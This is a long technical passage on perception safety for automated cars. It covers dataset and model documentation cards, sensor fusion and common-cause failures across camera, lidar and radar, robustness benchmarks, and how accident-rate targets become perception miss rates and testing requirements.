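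To measure such differences, engineers need group labels and enough people in each group. Suppose a detector finds 90% of adults and 80% of children. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 14 points, so the test can't rule out that the detector performs equally well on both. With 200 in each group, the margin is 7 points. Engineers also have to compare people in similar light and at similar distances. Otherwise, a group that appears mostly in night scenes will seem harder to detect even if darkness is the only cause.

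Many datasets don't allow this comparison. In a Model Card for a lidar detector, *LiDAR 3D Object Detection*, Beemelmanns (2025) reports no fairness test because the dataset has no information about groups of people. SMIRK's developers could label gender and age, but all the children in their simulator's catalogue are boys and all the road workers are men.

In Beemelmanns's card, the average precision is 96.09% for pedestrians, based on 1,720 samples, and 48.75% for two-wheelers, based on 56. He weights every class equally, which gives a mean of 84.57%. Weighting the classes by sample count would raise the mean to 95.9% and mostly hide the poor result for two-wheelers. The 56 samples are enough to raise concern but too few to measure the problem well, since a recall of about 50% on so few objects has a margin of error of 13 points.

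### From datasheets to Data Cards

Cañas, Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *A Methodology to Enhance Transparency for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describe several attempts to standardise this kind of information. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues proposed that each dataset come with a document stating why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. Mitchell and colleagues proposed Model Cards, which cover a model's intended use and its results under different conditions and for different groups of people. In 2022, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson introduced Data Cards, a more structured form of dataset documentation.

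For AIthena, Cañas and colleagues adapted the Model Card to automated driving. Their template has six sections:

- Introduction: authors, version, licence and contact details.
- Model details: architecture, training data and evaluation data.
- Intended use and recommendations: users, instructions and the limits of the ODD.
- Evaluation performance: metrics, results for subsets of the data, and monitoring after release.
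- Limitations and risks: known failures and the system's response outside the ODD.
- Ethical considerations: fairness, privacy and explainability.

They added an MLOps Card, a diagram of the tools used to collect data and to train, test and deploy the model. For datasets they recommend any popular generic card, reasoning that data used for a driving system will suit driving. But they also note that other people may have created the data for an unrelated purpose, which seems a good reason to ask for more detail about driving conditions.

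The Data Cards that AIthena later published do have an entry for scenes and the ODD. Their other sections cover the publisher and funding, the contents, sensitive data, version and maintenance, example data, access, provenance, and the groups of people represented. One of the two cards also covers annotation, known uses and known caveats.

Such a card helps engineers quickly rule out an unsuitable dataset. *V2AIX*, by Küppers, Busch and colleagues (2025), is the card for 1,257 gigabytes of recorded messages between vehicles and roadside units. It lists no labelled objects and only dry weather, in daytime and twilight, so an engineer who wants to test pedestrian detection at night in rain would know not to download it.

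A short card for an invented dataset that meets the three requirements above might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Can an auditor verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing pedestrian detection on city streets up to 50 km/h | Partly, by comparing it with the contents |
| Version | 1.2, with a checksum for every file | Yes, by recomputing the checksums |
| Size | 18,000 frames, 2,400 different pedestrians | Yes, by counting and checking a sample |
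| Conditions | 310 pedestrians at night in rain; no fog or snow | Yes, from the images, times and weather records |
| Sensors | Six cameras and one lidar, mounted 1.9 m above the road | Partly, from calibration files; fully, by inspecting the car |
| Annotation | Two annotators per frame; 1.4% of pedestrians missed in a check of 500 frames | Error rate yes, by repeating the check; number of annotators only from work logs |
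| Split | At least 200 m from all training recordings | Yes, with access to the training positions |
| Groups | 210 children; skin tone not recorded | Partly, because annotators estimated the ages |
| Selection | Chosen at random from 400 hours of driving | Only with the selection log and the unused recordings |
| Known caveats | Only six wheelchair users | This caveat yes; that there are no others, no |

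### When the card is wrong or incomplete

A dataset's publisher writes its card and can make mistakes without meaning to mislead. AIthena's *Synthetic data set generated using Simcenter Prescan* (2025) is a card that Siemens filled in for simulated scenes of a pedestrian crossing in front of a vehicle. Siemens gives the number of fields as 123456, which looks like a forgotten placeholder. It describes the weather as normal in one place but lists rain, snow and dense fog in another. It reports nine labels but names eight classes. It enters "None" under known caveats, although the dataset contains only one simple scenario.

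Omissions are harder to notice. Beemelmanns writes that he used 70% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, but not whether he split them by frame, recording or place, although the template asks for the method. Since the dataset is private, a reader can't tell whether leakage between these sets contributed to the 96.09% for pedestrians. In his card, he lists adverse conditions among the intended uses and warns that rain, snow and fog may make detections unreliable, but he enters "n/a" for results on subsets of the data.

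Companies may also omit information on purpose, because a list of the conditions in which a detector performs badly is valuable to competitors and possibly to attackers. Cañas and colleagues call intellectual property and security the main drawback for developers and leave the problem to further research. They also warn against treating the cards as assurance, whereas AIthena's *Data and Model Cards* lists a "safer and more robust system" among the cards' benefits. The warning is more convincing, because a card makes a car safer only if someone acts on it.

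Some of these weaknesses have practical remedies. Software can fill in counts and percentages directly from the data, which would probably have prevented most of the contradictions in the Siemens card. Version numbers and checksums tie the card to particular files, so nobody can replace the data unnoticed. Provenance records also log when and where each recording began, which sensor settings applied and who changed a label. In *Design and Implementation of a Data Model for AI Trustworthiness Assessment*, Naranjo, Aranjuelo and colleagues call a system traceable if people can identify each of its components and link it to the step that produced it. They also built a tool that assesses trustworthiness automatically and tried it on a pedestrian detector. But users enter the information themselves, so the tool can't correct a false statement.

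The strongest remedy is an independent audit. An auditor can examine the data confidentially, repeat the annotation check, and publish only whether the dataset met each requirement, which protects most commercial secrets. The requirements need to be public so that readers can tell what a pass means. A requirement for 10,000 images, for example, could be met with images of an empty motorway. The auditor also needs access to the recordings that the company left out, since the difficult cases may be among them.

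### Keeping the data up to date

A dataset can become less relevant when, for example, a city redesigns its crossings, electric scooters become common, or the manufacturer moves a camera. Developers respond by finding errors that occur in use, correcting or adding labels, retraining the model and releasing it again. Abbaspour and colleagues call this process a data flywheel.

Each time developers retrain a detector on cases it missed in a test, they can weaken the test set. If the detector now recognizes a pedestrian it was retrained on, that shows only that it has learned that example. Developers need new recordings of similar people in similar conditions to know whether they have solved the problem. They also have to repeat the old tests, because retraining can make the detector worse at something it did well before.

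Results from different versions of a dataset are not directly comparable. If an old detector found 90% of pedestrians in version 1.2 and a new one finds 88% in version 1.3, the new detector may be worse, or the new recordings may be harder. Running both detectors on version 1.3 would show whether the new detector is worse, as long as neither was trained on any of its recordings.

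## Combining sensors, and when they fail together

Good training data can't help a detector if fog hides a pedestrian from the camera. Developers therefore combine sensors that work in different ways, so that one may detect a pedestrian another misses. The benefit depends on how often the sensors miss the same pedestrian, which engineers can't calculate from the sensors' individual miss rates.

### What defeats each sensor

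A camera depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. Darkness reduces the contrast between a person and the background, and a low sun can wash out the image. Connected Places (2020), a British organisation that compiled definitions and tests for vehicle sensors, relates glare to dynamic range, the ratio between the strongest and weakest signals a sensor can handle. A camera with a small dynamic range saturates in direct sunlight or oncoming headlights, and the bright patch may hide a pedestrian.

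Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they work in the dark, but they can only detect objects that reflect enough of the signal back. A black coat that reflects 10% of a laser pulse returns an eighth as much energy as a pale coat that reflects 80%. Since the echo also weakens with the square of the distance, lidar loses a person in the black coat at about a third of the distance at which it loses a person in the pale one. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, and a person reflects much less than a car. Wet weather makes such weak reflectors even harder for radar to detect, according to *Rain Dampens the Autonomous Vehicle Parade*, an article from the electronics distributor DigiKey.

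Fog affects cameras and lidar together. Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, give a standard model of what a camera records:

observed brightness = e^(−βd) × true brightness + (1 − e^(−βd)) × brightness of the fog

Here d is the distance and β measures how strongly the air absorbs and scatters light. By convention, visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so a visibility of 50 metres means that β is 0.06 per metre. The pedestrian at 40 metres then keeps only 9% of her contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so if fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, the echo from her has less than 1% of its usual energy. Fog barely weakens radar waves, because they are much longer than the droplets are wide.

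| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Image saturates | Usually a minor effect | No effect |
| Darkness | Contrast falls | No effect | No effect |
| Fog | Contrast falls | Echoes weaken | Little effect |
| Spray | Drops cover the lens or hide the object | Drops can look like obstacles | Water on the cover weakens the signal |
| Weak reflection | Clothes match the background | Dark clothes return little light | People return much less than cars |

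Li and colleagues also tested real sensors, driving a car with a camera, a radar and a 16-beam lidar under an outdoor rain plant in Austria. They compared the sideways positions each sensor gave for nearby cars with those from a reference system. The camera's average error rose from 1.9 cm on a dry day to 8.8 cm in moderate rain at night, and the lidar's rose from 1.5 to 6.3 cm. The radar's stayed around half a metre. However, the reference system was accurate only to about 2.8 cm. The study's claim that heavy rain made lidar 4.8 times less accurate is therefore shaky, because it compares an error of 7.3 cm with one of 1.5 cm, which is smaller than the reference system's own margin of error.

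All three sensors produced more outliers (unusually large errors) on the rainy night than on the dry day: 265 against 140 for the camera, 227 against 115 for the lidar and 196 against 113 for the radar. One condition may have disturbed every sensor, but Li and colleagues give counts rather than shares of all detections. The radar also had only 109 outliers in equally heavy rain by day, and it doesn't need daylight, so neither rain nor darkness alone clearly explains its increase. The tests measured errors on cars that the sensors had detected, so they don't give a rate for missed pedestrians.

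### Where the signals are combined

In early fusion, the system uses the images to select or label raw lidar points before the main detector processes them. Frustum PointNet, one of the first such systems, finds an object in the image and then searches the lidar points only in that direction. This narrows the search, but it means the lidar can't make up for a pedestrian missed in the image. If the image step misses 1% of pedestrians and the lidar step misses 2% of the rest, the system misses almost 3%, which is worse than either step alone.

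Other detectors, including CMT, combine learned features. A network can then use clues that would be too weak on their own, such as a faint outline and two lidar points in the same place. But engineers can't easily trace a missed pedestrian to one sensor. CMT's sensor-contribution score doesn't solve this, because it measures attention rather than influence.

Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and then merges their bounding boxes. Engineers can test each detector separately and see in the log which ones detected a pedestrian. But if each detector discards boxes below a confidence of 0.3, two detections of the same pedestrian at 0.25 are lost before they can be merged.

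Detectors that combine features generally have higher published scores than those that use late fusion. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, late fusion reached a mean average precision of 66.7% on nuScenes, 1.2 points above lidar alone and below all four detectors that combine features. The networks differ, so the stage of fusion may not explain the whole gap. A developer may also accept a slightly lower score to have two detectors that engineers can check against each other.

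### When the sensors disagree

Suppose the camera detector reports a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and the lidar detector reports nothing. One way to resolve the conflict is with fixed rules. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* derives four from its data, with the share of matching objects that followed each rule:

- Trust the camera for a pedestrian or traffic cone with fewer than 5 lidar points (54% to 67%).
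- Treat any object beyond 50 metres with fewer than 5 points as doubtful (91%).
- Trust lidar for a large object beyond 50 metres with 5 to 20 points (58%).
- Trust both for a car within 30 metres with at least 50 points (89%).

Only one or two lidar beams reach the pedestrian at 40 metres, so the lidar probably records fewer than five points on her and the first rule accepts the camera's detection. Anyone can read and check these rules, but their weakness is that they come only from objects that were really there. If the camera detector mistakes a shadow for a person, the empty space also contains few lidar points, and the same rule accepts the false detection. The study recommends using the camera rules as a soft preference.

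Evidence theory offers a more gradual method. Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, apply it to roadside sensors. For each sensor, their software divides a total belief of 1 among "exists", "does not exist" and "unknown", which means the sensor gives no information either way. If a sensor with a trust factor of 0.7 misses an object in clear view, it contributes 0.7 to "does not exist" and 0.3 to "unknown". If another object blocks the view, all the belief goes to "unknown", so the miss has no effect.

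Suppose the camera has a trust factor of 0.8 and its detection passes every plausibility check, such as whether the object is on the road and has a possible size. It contributes 0.8 to "exists" and 0.2 to "unknown". The lidar, with a trust factor of 0.7, reports nothing. Multiplying their beliefs gives:

exists = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

does not exist = 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

unknown = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

conflict = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

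Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other three values by their sum, 0.44. The belief that the pedestrian exists becomes 0.55, with 0.32 for "does not exist" and 0.14 for "unknown". Yager's rule moves the conflict to "unknown" instead, which gives 0.24 for "exists", 0.14 for "does not exist" and 0.62 for "unknown". *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Patel and Jung, 2025) uses Yager's rule for simulated lidar detection in rain and fog because the evidence conflicted so strongly. Yager's rule seems the better choice for a car too, since a large "unknown" is a reason to slow down and check again, while Dempster's result doesn't show how little the sensors agreed.

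The result also depends on the trust factors. If engineers lower the lidar's factor to 0.2 in fog, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.76 that the pedestrian exists. They need test data from fog to know whether 0.2 is right.

More seriously, both rules treat the sensors' errors as independent. Suppose fog hides the pedestrian from the camera and the lidar, and only a radar with a trust factor of 0.5 detects her. If the software keeps the camera's and lidar's clear-weather factors of 0.8 and 0.7, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.06 that she exists and 0.89 that she doesn't. The rule counts the two missed detections as separate evidence that she isn't there, even though the same fog caused both.

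### How shared conditions multiply the misses

Suppose a camera detector misses 1% of pedestrians and a lidar detector misses 2%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.02% of cases (0.01 × 0.02), or one in 5,000.

Now suppose that 5% of the encounters happen in bad weather, when the camera misses 15% and the lidar 30%. To keep the overall rates at 1% and 2%, both must do better than average the rest of the time:

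camera in good weather = (1% − 0.05 × 15%) / 0.95 = 0.26%

lidar in good weather = (2% − 0.05 × 30%) / 0.95 = 0.53%

Adding the joint misses in bad and good weather gives

0.05 × 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.0026 × 0.0053 = 0.0023

So both detectors miss the same pedestrian in about 0.23% of cases, or one in 440. That is eleven times as often as before, although neither detector's overall miss rate has changed. More than 99% of these joint misses happen in bad weather.

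Even this calculation assumes that the misses are independent within each kind of weather. But fog varies in thickness, and the thickest fog is worst for both sensors. In the extreme case, the lidar would miss everyone the camera missed, and the joint miss rate would be 1%.

In a common-cause failure, one condition makes several supposedly separate channels fail together. Weather is one such condition, but there are others. If annotators leave wheelchair users out of the labels, neither the camera network nor the lidar network learns to detect them. If both sensors get their timestamps from the same faulty clock, their data may agree but show where a pedestrian was a moment ago. Both sensors can also shut down at once if a shared power supply or computer fails, or if a shared electronics box overheats. Adding another sensor on the same power supply doesn't protect the car if that supply fails.

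### Where camera and lidar each succeed

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* provides real data to compare with this calculation. It reports which of about 400,000 labelled objects a camera detector and a lidar detector each found when run separately on nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo's dataset. On nuScenes, the camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 21.3% of the time, but they did so 31.2% of the time.

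Distance explains some of this, because a remote object is harder for both. Yet the misses still coincide too often when the objects are at similar distances:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both, if independent | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
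| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

One likely reason the camera and lidar fail together is that a parked van can hide a person from both. Small objects are also harder for both to detect, because they cover few pixels and return few lidar points.

The miss rates are high partly because the study counts a detection only if the detected and labelled boxes, seen from above, overlap by more than 30% of their combined area. If a pedestrian's box is 70 cm square, an error of about 40 cm in one direction turns a detection into a miss. This penalises cameras in particular, because they judge distance less accurately. The rule therefore counts some badly placed detections as missed objects, although the study describes its labels as separating the two.

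The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8% of traffic cones, 13.7% of pedestrians, 5.3% of cars and 2.9% of trucks. Small objects return few laser pulses but may still be clear in an image. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, at 11.3%, although lidar-only detections were twice as common at that range. Lidar's advantage was larger behind the car than in front, possibly because the rear camera has a wider lens, which spreads its pixels over a larger area.

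The study's analysis found that distance was the most important factor beyond 50 metres, and that long distance combined with few lidar points did more harm than the two effects would separately. These findings don't support the sharp contrast in one of its main claims, that an object's size, and not its distance, determines which sensor detects it.

The researchers turned these patterns into a map that predicts each sensor's recall from the distance, direction and local density of lidar points. Adding the map to four existing fusion detectors raised their mean average precision by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. BEVFusion, a widely used detector, gained 1.1 points, but extra training without the map accounted for 0.3 of that. A random map made the detector slightly worse, so the measured pattern seems useful.

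The map is easier to inspect than weights inside a network, but it gives separate recall figures for the camera and the lidar. A safety argument requires the rate at which both fail together, and multiplying the two figures would repeat the mistake of assuming that their failures are independent. The map also leaves out weather and lighting, and its labels come from one pair of detectors. When the researchers tried other detectors, the percentages changed a lot, though cameras still helped more with pedestrians than with cars. That difference also held on KITTI and Waymo's dataset. The researchers tested the distance pattern and the combined effects only on nuScenes, and they did not include radar or false detections.

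### What happens when the data go bad

Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, created a benchmark that damages nuScenes recordings in ten ways, each at three levels of severity:

| Corruption | Sensors | From mildest to most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Camera | Increasing image noise |
| Excess brightness | Camera | Increasing overexposure |
| Missing images | Camera | 20% to 60% of frames lost |
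| Fewer points | Lidar | 70% to 90% of points lost |
| Fewer beams | Lidar | 16 to 4 of the 32 beams left |
| Fog | Both | Visibility of 300 to 50 metres |
| Snow | Both | 5 to 70 mm an hour |
| Motion blur | Both | Increasing random shifts in the data |
| Spatial misalignment | Both | 1° with a 20% probability to 3° with a 60% probability |
| Temporal misalignment | Both | Frozen frames with a probability of 20% to 60% |

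They compare detectors by relative resistance. For each corruption c, this adds the nuScenes Detection Scores at the three severities s and divides the total by that of a baseline detector, BEVFusion:

RRA_c = [sum over s of NDS(c, s)] / [sum over s of NDS_baseline(c, s)] − 1

In fog, for example, CMT had an average NDS of about 0.588 and BEVFusion about 0.537, so CMT's relative resistance was 9.4%. The mean over all ten corruptions gives one score for each detector. This score favours detectors that do better on clean data. CMT's clean NDS was 0.729 and BEVFusion's was 0.714, so CMT would score about 2% even if corruption lowered both by the same proportion.

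Most of the detectors depended far more on lidar than on cameras. TransFusion, which chooses its candidate objects from lidar points, kept 98.5% of its NDS on clean data when camera frames were missing but only 63.3% when lidar beams were missing. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) likewise found that all the detectors it tested lost more accuracy from corrupted lidar than from corrupted images. A detector that relies little on its cameras may seem robust to camera faults, but the cameras can't compensate much when the lidar fails.

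A detector's design also affects how much performance it loses when sensor data degrade. In fog, DeepInteraction, which mixes image and lidar features early, kept only 58% of its clean NDS. SparseFusion, which has largely separate branches for each sensor, kept 77%, and CMT kept 81%. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute CMT's robustness partly to training in which it sometimes received only camera data or only lidar data. In their later study of CMT's explanations and uncertainty, they tested this idea by training each of six detectors with and without masking whole sensors.

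| Detector | Mean relative resistance: ordinary, masked | NDS on clean data: ordinary, masked |
|---|---|---|
| CMT | 0.9%, 7.2% | 0.719, 0.729 |
| DeepInteraction | −7.2%, −1.2% | 0.691, 0.706 |
| SparseFusion | 3.0%, 5.0% | 0.732, 0.733 |
| IS-Fusion | 0.8%, 2.7% | 0.725, 0.737 |
| TransFusion | −1.7%, −2.0% | 0.708, 0.705 |
| BEVFusion | 0%, −5.5% | 0.714, 0.687 |

Masking helped four detectors, made little difference to TransFusion and harmed BEVFusion. Most of the harm to BEVFusion was a general drop in performance, since its NDS on clean data fell by almost 4%. BEVFusion joins the two sets of features directly, so a missing sensor leaves a large gap in the input to every later step, while CMT's queries can gather information from whichever tokens remain. This design difference may explain the different results, though Beemelmanns and colleagues don't test it. Developers can't assume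 that a remedy that works for one architecture will work for another.

None of this measures performance in real bad weather. MultiCorrupt's software adds fog or snow to recordings that nuScenes cars made without it, so the people in those scenes aren't huddled under umbrellas and the sensors aren't covered in road dirt. Real adverse-weather datasets exist, but Beemelmanns and colleagues point out that they are difficult to compare directly with nuScenes because their sensors and scenes differ. Simulated corruption is most useful for showing that a detector has a weakness, since a good score doesn't prove that the car can drive in fog.

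The average also gives every corruption equal weight, although a car may encounter darkness every evening and misaligned sensors only once a year. Dong (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions*, tested 24 detectors on 27 corruptions and found that motion-related corruptions were the most damaging. If a detector performs well on the other corruptions, its average could hide this weakness.

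### Keeping the sensors aligned and measuring their errors

If a lidar turns by 1 degree on its mount, a pedestrian 40 metres away appears about 70 cm to one side of their true position. At 3 degrees, the error is 2.1 metres. Fusion can make these errors more harmful, because the software may give the misaligned sensor more weight than an accurate one.

When two sensors report positions x₁ and x₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, a common way to combine them is

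fused position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Inverse-variance weighting gives the more precise sensor more weight. Suppose a pedestrian is 2.1 metres to the right of the car's path. The camera detector places her at 2.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The lidar has rotated 1 degree out of alignment, so its detector places her at 2.8 metres, but the software still assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The fused position is 2.74 metres, with a stated standard deviation of 0.09 metres. Its actual error is 0.64 metres, compared with 0.1 metres for the camera alone.

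In the AutoSens interview *Measuring Trust*, Paola Iacomussi, a researcher at Italy's national metrology institute, says that engineers commonly treat sensor data as exact and don't carry measurement uncertainty through to the fused result, which is why such mistakes can go unnoticed. She also distinguishes calibration, which compares a sensor's readings with known reference values and quantifies their uncertainty, from the alignment check a garage may do to confirm that the sensor points in the right direction. That uncertainty can change with age, weather, accidents and repairs.

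Calibrating millions of sensors individually isn't realistic, so researchers are investigating statistical methods. A manufacturer might calibrate a sample from each production batch and estimate how much the rest vary. This would reveal a badly made batch, but not a sensor that someone knocked out of place in a car park.

Comparing sensors during use can catch some of those cases. In the example, the 0.6-metre difference between the camera and lidar could happen by chance for one pedestrian, but the same offset for a hundred objects would point to a misaligned sensor. Geissler and colleagues tested a similar idea on a simulated road with 12 radars. When they turned one radar by a few degrees, it missed more of the objects that its neighbours reported, and the estimated probability that objects existed fell along about 100 metres of road.

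However, their method assumes that only one sensor is faulty at a time. If a collision bends a roof rack that holds both the camera and the lidar, the two may still agree while both are wrong. To detect that, the car has to compare their measurements with something that doesn't depend on the rack, such as a radar in the bumper or landmarks on a map.

### Is a camera enough?

Tesla is the best-known company to rely on cameras for automated driving. Supporters of this approach argue that people drive with their eyes, that cameras are cheap, and that extra sensors create conflicts the software must resolve. The lidar maker Ouster disagrees. Its vice-president for automotive products, Mark Sandoval, told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International that "sensor redundancy is key". He argued that cameras lack depth perception and perform poorly in bad weather and at night.

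Ouster has a commercial interest in this view, and Sandoval overstates the problem with depth, since networks can estimate distance from images, though less accurately than lidar. But the example in which bad weather affects both sensors supports his main point. In that example, the camera alone misses 1% of pedestrians, and adding lidar reduces this to 0.23%. Failures with a common cause remove much of the expected benefit, but lidar still catches more than three quarters of the pedestrians the camera misses.

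The same figures weaken the argument about conflicts. Each time the lidar detects someone the camera missed, the sensors disagree. Removing the lidar removes the disagreement, but the car then has no sign that the camera has missed anyone. However, a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian also brakes for both sensors' false alarms, so developers have to show that the extra detections justify the unnecessary braking.

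The comparison with human eyes is fair in clear conditions, where an image usually contains enough information to drive. In thick fog, people also fail to see pedestrians, and careful drivers slow down or stop, as a camera-only car could. If it didn't drive in the bad weather of the example, it would miss 0.26% of pedestrians, almost as few as the car with both sensors misses in all weathers. A narrower operational design domain could therefore reduce misses nearly as much as adding lidar, as long as the car reliably recognised bad weather and had somewhere safe to stop. With both sensors and the same restriction, the joint miss rate would be about 0.0014% if misses in good weather are independent.

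Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, has promoted a different way of using several sensors, with one complete perception channel based on cameras and another based on radar and lidar. Engineers can test the channels separately and multiply their failure rates, which would require far less driving than testing for very rare joint failures. In the example, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of 0.02%, but the true rate is 0.23%. Separate channels make it easier to tell which one failed, but developers still have to measure how often both fail in the same conditions.

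Developers should choose a further sensor for how well it works in those conditions. Suppose a developer adds a radar that misses 5% of pedestrians in every kind of weather. If its misses are independent of the other sensors' misses, the share of pedestrians missed by all three sensors falls to about 0.011%. Adding a second lidar as good as the first would only reduce it to about 0.07%, even if the two lidars' misses were independent within each kind of weather. The radar helps more despite its higher overall miss rate, because that rate doesn't rise in the weather where the camera and lidar miss the most pedestrians. However, 5% is optimistic for present-day radar, and a developer would have to show that it holds for pedestrians in heavy rain.

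## Estimating how often perception fails

The miss rates in the sensor examples, such as 1% for a camera and 5% for a radar, were assumptions. To replace them with measurements, engineers first have to decide what counts as a miss and how many misses they can accept. They can then work out how much testing they need, which can be hundreds of millions of miles for rare failures.

### What counts as a failure

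Missed frames are the easiest failure to count. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. It has 1.2 seconds, or 12 frames, to detect a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in time for the car to stop. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in all 12 frames would be 0.1¹², or one in a trillion.

But successive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever hides her in one frame usually hides her in the next. Suppose 2% of pedestrians are hard to detect, perhaps because they wear dark clothes against a dark background, and the detector misses them in 90% of frames. It misses everyone else in 8.4% of frames, so the overall rate is still 10%. The chance of missing a randomly chosen pedestrian in all 12 frames is now

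0.02 × 0.9¹² + 0.98 × 0.084¹² = 0.0056

or about one in 180. The researchers behind *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* took a precaution against this kind of correlation. When they tested a model that predicts which sensors will miss an object, they never split one scene between the training and test data.

Counting each person once avoids the problem, but it gives a pedestrian on the far pavement the same weight as one in front of the car. For a safety argument, engineers need to count missed objects that matter for the next manoeuvre. They could count a failure when someone is entering the car's path and the system hasn't reported them before the car is too close to stop. At 50 km/h, the car needs 23 metres to stop on the dry road of the earlier example and 31 metres on the wet one. First detecting a pedestrian at 28 metres would therefore count as a failure only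 on the wet road.

Some researchers build this kind of judgement into the score. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weight objects by their distance, orientation and speed relative to the car. They compared nine detectors on nuScenes, and in several settings the detectors that ranked highest on the benchmark were not the best ones for safety. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes a similar model, which combines scores for distance, a colliding trajectory and time to collision into one weight per object. Safety-weighted recall is then

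safety-weighted recall = total weight of detected objects / total weight of all objects

Suppose nine pedestrians on the pavement have a weight of 0.1 each and one in the road has a weight of 0.9. A detector that misses only the pedestrian in the road has an ordinary recall of 90% but a weighted recall of 50%.

The direction of an error in the box's position also matters. If a detector places a pedestrian a metre too far away, the car has a metre less room than the planner calculates, whereas placing the pedestrian a metre too close only makes the car brake early. Ordinary overlap penalises both errors equally. The metric in *USC* (2022) distinguishes them by combining the share of the real object that the box covers with a ratio of predicted to true distance.

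These scores help engineers choose between detectors, but they depend on someone's choice of weights and aren't probabilities. To estimate an accident rate, engineers still have to count dangerous misses.

Anyone estimating how often a detector misses people also has to define which people count. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* suggests limiting the detector's task to people who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden. These limits make a claimed failure rate testable, but they exclude the woman under the Cruise taxi and anyone still mostly hidden while stepping out from behind a van. Another part of the system has to protect those people.

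### From a tolerable accident rate to a perception target

ISO 21448 allows several principles for deciding how much risk is acceptable, including that a new system be at least as good as the system or driver it replaces, and that its benefits outweigh any new risks. Developers then break the overall criterion down into measurable targets for each class of scenario, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*.

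The example below starts from the rate for American drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) also uses as a benchmark. All other figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | All road deaths | 10.9 deaths per billion miles |
| Pedestrians | 15% of those deaths | 1.6 deaths per billion miles |
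| Safety goal | Half the human rate | 0.82 deaths per billion miles |
| Perception's share | Half; planning, brakes and other causes get the rest | 0.41 deaths per billion miles |
| Exposure | The car must brake for a pedestrian once every 100 miles | 41 deaths per billion encounters |
| Severity | One in ten collisions after a miss is fatal | 410 collisions per billion encounters |
| Other protections | An emergency brake or the pedestrian's own reaction prevents nine in ten collisions after a miss | 4,100 misses per billion encounters |

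The target is therefore for perception to miss no more than about one pedestrian in 250,000 encounters. This assumes that the car has to brake for a pedestrian every 100 miles. If it has to brake for one every 10 miles, the target becomes one in 2.5 million. The benchmark also includes motorways, where there are few pedestrians, so a city taxi service would need a benchmark for city streets.

The assumption about other protections needs particular care, because the emergency brake has to work in the encounters where the main perception system has failed. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, so it doesn't show whether the brake would work in those encounters. If fog blinds the brake's sensors too, and half the misses lead to a collision instead of a tenth, the target tightens to about one in 1.2 million.

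*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) sets out a more systematic version for a simulated underwater robot. After a hazard and operability study, the researchers linked the causes of each hazard to its consequences in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. One branch runs from a misclassified object to the robot coming too close to equipment it is inspecting. Engineers can adjust the probabilities at the bottom of the tree until the accident rate at the top is tolerable. The researchers suggested human divers as the benchmark, but there were few records of how often divers have accidents. Developers of automated cars can start from the accident rate of human drivers.

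### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose perception fails with probability p in each encounter. The chance of no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small, and this falls to 5% when np is 3. If n encounters produce no failures, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n

approximately. If p were any higher, such a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

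To support a target of one miss in 250,000 encounters, a developer needs 750,000 encounters without a miss, or 75 million miles at one encounter every 100 miles. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, and the requirement to almost 1.2 million encounters. Someone also has to check the recordings for misses. The encounters have to be independent, so 750,000 crossings at the same well-lit junction would not be enough.

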